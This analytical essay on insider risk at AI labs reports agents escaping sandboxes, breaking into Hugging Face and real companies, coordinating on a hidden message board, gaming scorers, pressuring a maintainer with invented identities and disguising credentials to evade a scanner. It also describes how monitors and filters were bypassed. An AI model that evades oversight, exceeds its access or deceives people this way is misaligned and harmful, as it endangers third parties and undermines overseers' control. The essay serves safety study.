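Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. This gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of the August 2026 Risk Report.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

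Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the novices that CB-1 covers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The contractors did not necessarily have helpful-only models, because turning off the filters does not remove a model's trained refusals. But Anthropic had added the filters because it did not want to rely on refusals alone.

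How Anthropic found the gap is unclear. The gap ended in the same month that an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms, so investigating one may have exposed the other.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The search produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
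|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Contractors whose job was to test the model with harmful requests | 378 |
| Other contractors | 62 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

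This is good evidence that contractors were not misusing the models in large numbers, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and the average contractor had time for far more than that. An attacker could also have spread the work over many short conversations, and a review that judged each transcript separately could miss it. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days: work on a biological weapon may never produce a single request that looks harmful by itself (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

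The illustrative numbers give a sense of what the gap might have added. If malicious people were as rare among the 50,000 contractors as among the public, and no safeguards stopped them, the expected toll would be

*50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 × 1 × 10,000 = 0.5 deaths a year.*

That is 25 times the figure for employees, but only 0.5% of the figure for public misuse. The calculation treats contractors as a random sample of the population, but people who know about a weakness do not apply for jobs at random. If just one of the example's 100 malicious people had taken such a job, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, the same as the example assigns to theft of the weights. Anthropic had overlooked the gap, so outsiders probably did not know about it either, which makes that case less likely.

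### What the gap implies about other gaps

In the second failure, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. This may be the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions.

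Anthropic wrote that finding the contractor gap "leads us to believe that there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues". It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, which it published in February while the gap was still open. In August, the company changed its February rating for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

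Thezvi concludes that if somebody claims to have got past a company's filters, there is a good chance they found a route where the filters were not running, without needing a clever jailbreak. Tests of how well a filter resists jailbreaks cannot detect this failure.

No other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. This gives little reassurance that other developers don't have the same problem, because a company could have it for a long time without noticing if an exemption also turns off its own logging.

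The contractors were giving feedback, an ordinary part of training a commercial model, so stopping automated alignment research would not have closed the gap. The research might eventually reduce this risk if agents took over some of the testing that now requires thousands of people to have special access.

### How closely Anthropic monitors its staff

Employees are easier to identify than contractors, but knowing who they are is different from knowing what they do with a model. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to check samples of internal traffic after the fact. Ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates:

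| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools | All of it |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Actions by common coding agents that could have a real effect | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

Suppose an employee sends 50 ordinary chat requests about a pathogen. At the lowest rate, the chance that a monitor checks at least one of them is

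*1 − 0.9998⁵⁰ ≈ 1%.*

At the 0.2% rate it is about 10%. A check also doesn't guarantee detection. A second stage of the system discards false alarms so that researchers have only about 50 cases a week to read. According to thezvi, it also discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's tests.

These monitors were built mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. A model that helps an employee with a weapon, as asked, has done neither. The monitoring also doesn't cover some non-coding uses, though Anthropic logs most of them. Those logs could help investigators after an incident, and might deter an employee who knows about them. Anthropic may have other controls aimed at staff misuse, but the monitoring it has described would be a poor way to catch a malicious employee who only asks questions.

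Companies do not log all of their employees' AI use. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A dishonest employee could have exploited the same setup. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee who uses such computers.

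### A narrower promise about insiders

Anthropic weakened its written commitments on theft by insiders in the spring of 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" at ASL-3, with an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) reduced the promise to "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from people who have no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has that access, or can request it for a limited time, became a "sophisticated" risk and fell outside the standard. The label depends on access, not skill, so an ordinary engineer who works on those systems counts as sophisticated.

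The change clearly narrowed the standard, which still covered employees who would have to break in but no longer covered those who already had access. The policy's changelog records the change as a narrowing. It came in the same month that Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3.

Anthropic's main reason was that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people a model without safeguards. This is sound if an employee who steals a model keeps the copy. But an employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that afterwards as it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic gave a separate reason for its automated-research threshold, which was that the danger there comes from sabotage by AI systems and generally does not depend on theft.

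In August 2026, the standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders, although Anthropic's models had become much more capable. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against such insiders or the most capable states. If so, that is a reason to limit how many people count as sophisticated insiders.

The narrowing applied only to theft. Both versions allowed trusted users to use models under weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. The contractor platforms appear to have fallen short of this standard, since the vendors' vetting was poor and the system did not record suspicious requests. The platforms did keep transcripts, which Anthropic needed to carry out its review.

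### The arrest at OpenAI

US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Justice Department alleges that on about 30 September, staff found a recorder with encrypted contents plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where somebody had installed it about two days earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI asked its own AI models to work out what the device was, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

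Prosecutors say cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. He had allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October, according to the complaint, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found a similar device along with the engineer's wallet and identity card.

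ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials described the recording as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026). TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights.

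If the allegations are true, this was an attempt to steal information that involved neither a model's weights nor its help with an attack. The case still bears on how much a developer can rely on knowing its staff. The engineer had worked at OpenAI for more than a year. Checks at hiring can miss a person's intentions, and those intentions can change later. The evidence in the complaint came from cameras, records of searches and a physical inspection, all of which a company could also use to investigate suspected misuse of a model. A ban on alignment research would not have prevented the alleged use of a recorder in a meeting room.

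### An access rule based on nationality

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its national security export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

The government was worried about customers getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and no one had publicly alleged that an employee had misused either model. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no such restriction. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

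Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before the order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of national security. The order is therefore a poor guide to what a government would do if it were worried specifically about insiders.

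There is no public evidence of how the order affected safety research in the 18 days before the government lifted it on 30 June, including how many researchers lost access or which experiments, if any, they had to stop. The order did not cover Opus 4.8, which powered the agents in the August study of ten alignment failures, so work of that kind could probably have continued. Research on Mythos 5 itself would have been harder to move to another model.

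An order like this could also affect who is willing to do the research. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. If he is right, a rule meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners would give China experienced researchers and leave American laboratories with fewer people to supervise automated research. Ball, by contrast, suggested that some safety-minded employees might welcome the order because it could slow AI development.

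### Limiting access without stopping the research

A developer can reduce insider risk by controlling who may use which version of a model. Keeping filters on by default would help most, because most employees and contractors don't need dangerous biological answers. The contractor gap happened because one flag exempted a whole category of traffic. Exemptions that apply to named people, for a stated project and a limited time, would contain such a mistake. A developer could also test every route into its models daily with a request that the filters should block, which would have exposed the contractor gap almost immediately.

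In the illustrative laboratory, employees and contractors with access to the model without safeguards account for about 0.52 expected deaths a year. If 20 cleared researchers kept helpful-only access and everyone else got filters that fail 10% of the time, as they do for the public, the total would fall to about 0.05. Stopping alignment research, which ended access for 200 employees in the earlier example, would reduce the total by only 0.002. The filters would be less effective against an insider who keeps trying until a jailbreak works, so the real reduction could be well below tenfold, but it would still be much larger than the reduction from stopping alignment research.

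Separate permissions limit what a person can do beyond asking questions. A researcher who directs agents through a central server doesn't need to copy the weights, and an agent that analyses experiments usually doesn't need access to the training system. Limits on agents also protect against outsiders who hijack them. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page to make an exempted agent work for them. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with a biological weapon. It argues that people already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, and that nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale. An agent with no exemption and no open internet access would be even safer.

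Logging is the weakest of these measures if nobody reads the logs, but it makes an investigation possible and is cheap compared with running the models. Anthropic plans to keep central logs and have AI search them, but has so far reported only some progress towards those logs. To catch staff misuse, the AI would have to look for people getting dangerous help from an obedient model, as well as for models that disobey.

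Small cleared teams are the best arrangement for helpful-only models, provided the team cannot approve its own requests. A company can interview each member of a 20-person team, repeat the checks every year and require a second person to approve sensitive work. But whoever chooses the team gains power over the most dangerous versions of the model, and few colleagues are in a position to notice misuse. Clearance also takes time, so a company that chooses its team only after a model crosses the threshold could lose weeks of research on safeguards. Most other alignment experiments could continue on the filtered version in the meantime.

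## Do attack skills arrive together with the ability to act alone?

Vetting staff and limiting their access does not prevent harm that a model causes without being asked. In the illustrative laboratory, such harm accounted for 5 of the roughly 15 expected deaths a year. A supporter of the strict rule can therefore accept that the employees are honest and the weights are secure, and still object to the research. On this view, a model good enough to help an attacker is probably almost good enough to attack something by itself. The laboratory should therefore stop at the misuse threshold, because the autonomy threshold is close and the laboratory might notice too late that the model has crossed it.

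Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) took a similar view in April in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a sign of possible loss of control, and to ask what such a model would do given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect enforcement. Within four months, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported models that broke into real systems, or tried to, without being asked.

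### Why the same training could teach both

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earned a high score more likely. To finish a task that would take a person all day, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails, and keep trying other approaches. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same, but tries to make the code fail in a way an attacker could exploit.

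Mythos Preview is the clearest example of attack skills and autonomy developing together. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, and that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. If hacking skills usually develop this way, they should improve at about the same time as the ability to work alone.

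Training can also change what an agent is inclined to do. If a broken task lets an agent score highly by getting around the rules, training rewards it for doing so, and it may then look for ways around the rules in other tasks.

### How closely the scores rise together

The best data on timing come from measurements of task length. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

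AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this measure doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The safety research firm Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

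The similar rates fit the idea of a common cause, but two skills can grow equally fast for different reasons. The estimates are also uncertain. AISI's earlier figure, from November 2025, was eight months, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length.

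A more direct test is whether the models that lead in one skill also lead in others. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on one test therefore typically accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank on a test of another kind (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly found that one general factor captures about half of the variance in scores.

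Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. Epoch also sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for biology or hacking. Its figures are fairly good evidence that AI skills tend to improve together, but only indirect evidence about the skills that matter here.

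Attack skill can also advance by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Yet AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that attack skill jumped further than general software skill.

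Biology followed a different timetable. The table draws on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025.

| Skill | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Better than PhD-level experts for the first time, early 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% success |
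| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success |

Models outscored the experts on biology questions when they could still complete almost no hour-long software tasks. The gap was smaller for practical laboratory help, because models did not write feasible protocols until late 2024. Even so, a rule that treated biological knowledge as a sign of autonomy would have flagged models in early 2024 that could barely work alone for an hour.

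### Why hacking matters more than biology here

A laboratory usually confines an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The sandbox is software, so a model that can find and exploit software flaws may be able to escape it.

Knowing how to make a pathogen gives a model no comparable way to escape. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of only the internet. That is substantial uplift, but a model that tried to cause an epidemic by itself would still need people or machines to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

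That barrier could weaken as laboratories automate, and OpenAI's Critical level for biology already includes a model that completes the engineering through connected equipment. A model could also deceive people into helping. For now, though, crossing a biology threshold mostly indicates danger from people who misuse the model, while crossing a cyber threshold also indicates danger from the model itself.

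### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. In this test, agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service to get online. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using login details that people had accidentally exposed, and copied four private code repositories. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and, a day later, linked it to the intrusion.

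METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had improvised a message board, even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Both investigations found that the agents were trying to get a high score. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for answers online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes that prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

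Broken tasks prompted much of the agents' discussion on the board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

Training contributed too. OpenAI found that the internal model probed its surroundings increasingly often over part of its training and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that couldn't do this. The agent took administrator control of its environment to make the change, and was rewarded.

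OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and linked it to an ExploitGym run, but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the internal service, and they shut it down and added restrictions. The hacking tests resumed two days later, and agents found another way out the day after that.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives in response to direct evidence of what the model had done. It responded less strictly to Astra's rating on a misuse threshold in August, when it paused only the work that fell short of new security requirements.

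### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three unauthorised intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left access open, so they did not have to break out of it to reach real companies.

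In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack.

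Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence that the systems were real in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. It had at first regarded the cases as closer to operational mistakes, because the models often wrote that the internet they saw was a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Clearer evidence did not change Mythos 5's actions much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

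It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The reasoning was still dangerous because it could mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

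### The case at AISI

AISI found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

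One Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to solve the exercise. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it thought alignment training made such instructions unnecessary.

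Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Even so, the gap suggests that two models with strong hacking skills can differ greatly in how readily they misuse those skills.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

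OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case most like automated research, which began outside a hacking test. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, then paused that access because of behaviour its existing tests had not revealed.

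In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a significant improvement. It was told to report only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions told participants to post results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, got out, and posted its results on GitHub. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

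OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the work throughout and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed had low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. It had added monitoring to one internal use of its models, but its hacking tests still ran without comparable protection.

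Alignment research agents work under some of the conditions that preceded these failures. They pursue a score for hours or days, and some of their problems may have no good answer. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents cheated by working out the correct labels from changes in their score. Opus 4.6 did this inside its assigned environment, but a model more skilled at hacking might look for the labels on another machine.

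### A model as an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Apollo Research conclude from such behaviour that organisations should treat a model with authorised access as they would a human insider. The usual American definition of insider risk covers employees who cause harm through carelessness as well as malice. The memo concerns government agencies that give models access to classified material, but an alignment laboratory also gives its agents access to code, computing power and credentials.

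Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail. They call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable", which overstates the similarity. A laboratory can give a model the same opportunity to misbehave a thousand times before trusting it, which it cannot do with an employee. But copies of a model share the same faults, so asking a second copy to approve a sensitive request may add very little, while requiring a second employee's approval is a useful safeguard.

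### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, mainly because of AISI's case, according to ai.rud.is, although it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change was a precaution.

The September assessment gave that precaution more support. Anthropic described the behaviour as more severe than anything in its earlier published assessments, but did not consider it a new kind of misalignment. "Low" still describes the chance of a catastrophe, and none of the cases came close to one. These cases are better evidence that models will sometimes break into real systems than that models could do so on a catastrophic scale.

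### The reply from people who would continue the research

Defenders of internal research can point out that models did not reach the thresholds at the same time. OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cyber came about seven months apart, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that received the cyber rating, was still below the High threshold for improving AI. If crossing one threshold reliably meant that the others were close, the gaps should have been small and fairly regular.

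They can add that skill alone does not make a model attack anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved nearly as much.

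The models might behave differently outside the simulations, but the comparison holds most of the model's abilities fixed, so its training on faulty tasks explains the change much better than its hacking skill does. In April, Anthropic had already frozen changes to its main training environments for about a month and found such problems in more than 10% of them.

Results from newer models give some further support. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A developer can apparently reduce the behaviour from one model to the next, but 30% is still far too high for an agent with access to anything important.

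The reply's last point is that developers can measure autonomy directly instead of inferring it from skill at biology or hacking. They can test whether a model completes long tasks, copies itself to other computers or escapes from a sandbox. Such tests measure ability reasonably well, but tests of inclination had a poor record in 2026. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not indicate misalignment as severe as the company later found in Mythos 5, and OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model. Both companies have since added tests based on what went wrong, which should catch similar failures but may miss different ones.

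### How much warning a misuse threshold gives

Where direct tests fail, a misuse threshold might still be useful as an early warning. How early depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how fast models improve:

*warning time = doubling time × number of doublings between the thresholds.*

Suppose a model crosses a cyber misuse threshold when it can do three-hour hacking tasks, and an autonomy threshold when it can do twelve-hour ones. Going from three hours to twelve takes two doublings, so at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the laboratory would have about 9.4 months of warning. If the next model arrived seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did, the warning would shrink to less than two and a half months.

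A rule based on OpenAI's High threshold would have given roughly no warning of a model breaking into real systems, at least when somebody had left the model's internet access open. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February. The models came from different companies but were about equally good at hacking. Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could both complete tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 50% reliability.

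It would have given more warning of a model breaking out by itself. OpenAI had five months between that first High rating and the attack on Hugging Face. It did not use them to secure the tests in which the attack began, even though its framework linked High cyber skill to the need for protection against misalignment. The threshold was a useful warning of what models could do, but OpenAI applied it too narrowly.

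The first biological crossings came even earlier, in May and July 2025, but the extra time is largely a coincidence. Skill at biology does not help a model escape from a sandbox, and the biological rating would have been the same if hacking skill had developed a year later. That rating is therefore of very little use to a laboratory that wants to know whether it can contain its agents. The laboratory would learn much more by testing whether they can escape.

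When a model crosses a cyber threshold, its developer has good reason to assume that the sandbox may fail and to tighten the other safeguards. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. At OpenAI, agents defeated the isolation, so a model at that level also needs live monitoring and a way to stop it quickly. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution would remove one of the strongest pressures to cheat. OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT could make the internal model's attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in its tests. Developers can take all of these measures without giving up alignment research.

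A ban on that research would have prevented few of the cases. The sandbox escape during the training benchmark came from the kind of work a ban might cover, but the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere came from tests of hacking ability. Developers run such tests to check whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold, and they turn the safeguards off to get an accurate answer. A laboratory that stopped its alignment research at the threshold would still have to run these tests on every new model.

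## Can an AI alignment researcher be built without the attack skills?

A laboratory worried about its agents' attack skills could try to build agents that lack them. An agent that could run alignment experiments but knew little about pathogens or software exploits would stay below the misuse thresholds, so the laboratory could use it even under the strict rule. It would also be less helpful to a dishonest employee and less dangerous if stolen.

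A developer can prevent a model from learning attack skills by leaving the dangerous material out of its training data (data filtering), or remove them by training the finished model further to destroy what it has learned about a subject (unlearning). Refusal training and filters on a model's answers leave the skills in the weights, so anyone who stole the weights could still use them. A developer can also keep separate models for separate work, so that only a few people and agents use the one with the dangerous skills.

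### Leaving biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms typical of weapons-relevant biology, and their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more of them, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training.

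The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

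The filtering was also hard to undo by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of texts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

That is still a small obstacle for anyone who has the right texts. The 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of what the models first trained on, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100. Good texts are harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend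 tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Filtering therefore protects much better against the novices that CB-1 covers than against a state with its own biologists.

Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an agent with web search could look up much of what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need help understanding the passage or working out why an experiment failed, and multiple-choice questions do not measure how well a model gives that help.

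Anthropic ran a similar experiment on weapons knowledge more broadly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

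### Does filtering work on larger models?

Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has published a comparable biology experiment at that size, but the trend among small models is encouraging.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so an article on farming could lose a sentence about vaccines and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology,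 the nearest subject, and had no effect on other sciences.

The effect grew with model size, because extra size improves unfiltered models more than filtered ones on the forbidden subject. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids and can predict how a mutation will change a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and left other predictions almost unchanged.

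However, the damage at the largest size was severe for the family of viruses that includes HIV and close to zero for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. A laboratory that relied on such a filter would need to check it for each virus.

Commercial practice is another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, though none gave precise details. Both companies still treated models that year as possibly past their biological thresholds. Their filters may have been much weaker than the experimental ones, but light filtering evidently does not keep a frontier model below the threshold.

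### Removing knowledge later, or keeping it apart

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering, since a laboratory could apply it to a model it already has, but it is much easier to undo. Rathi and Radford compared their filter with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject while trying to preserve it elsewhere. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge after the strongest form of token filtering as after RMU.

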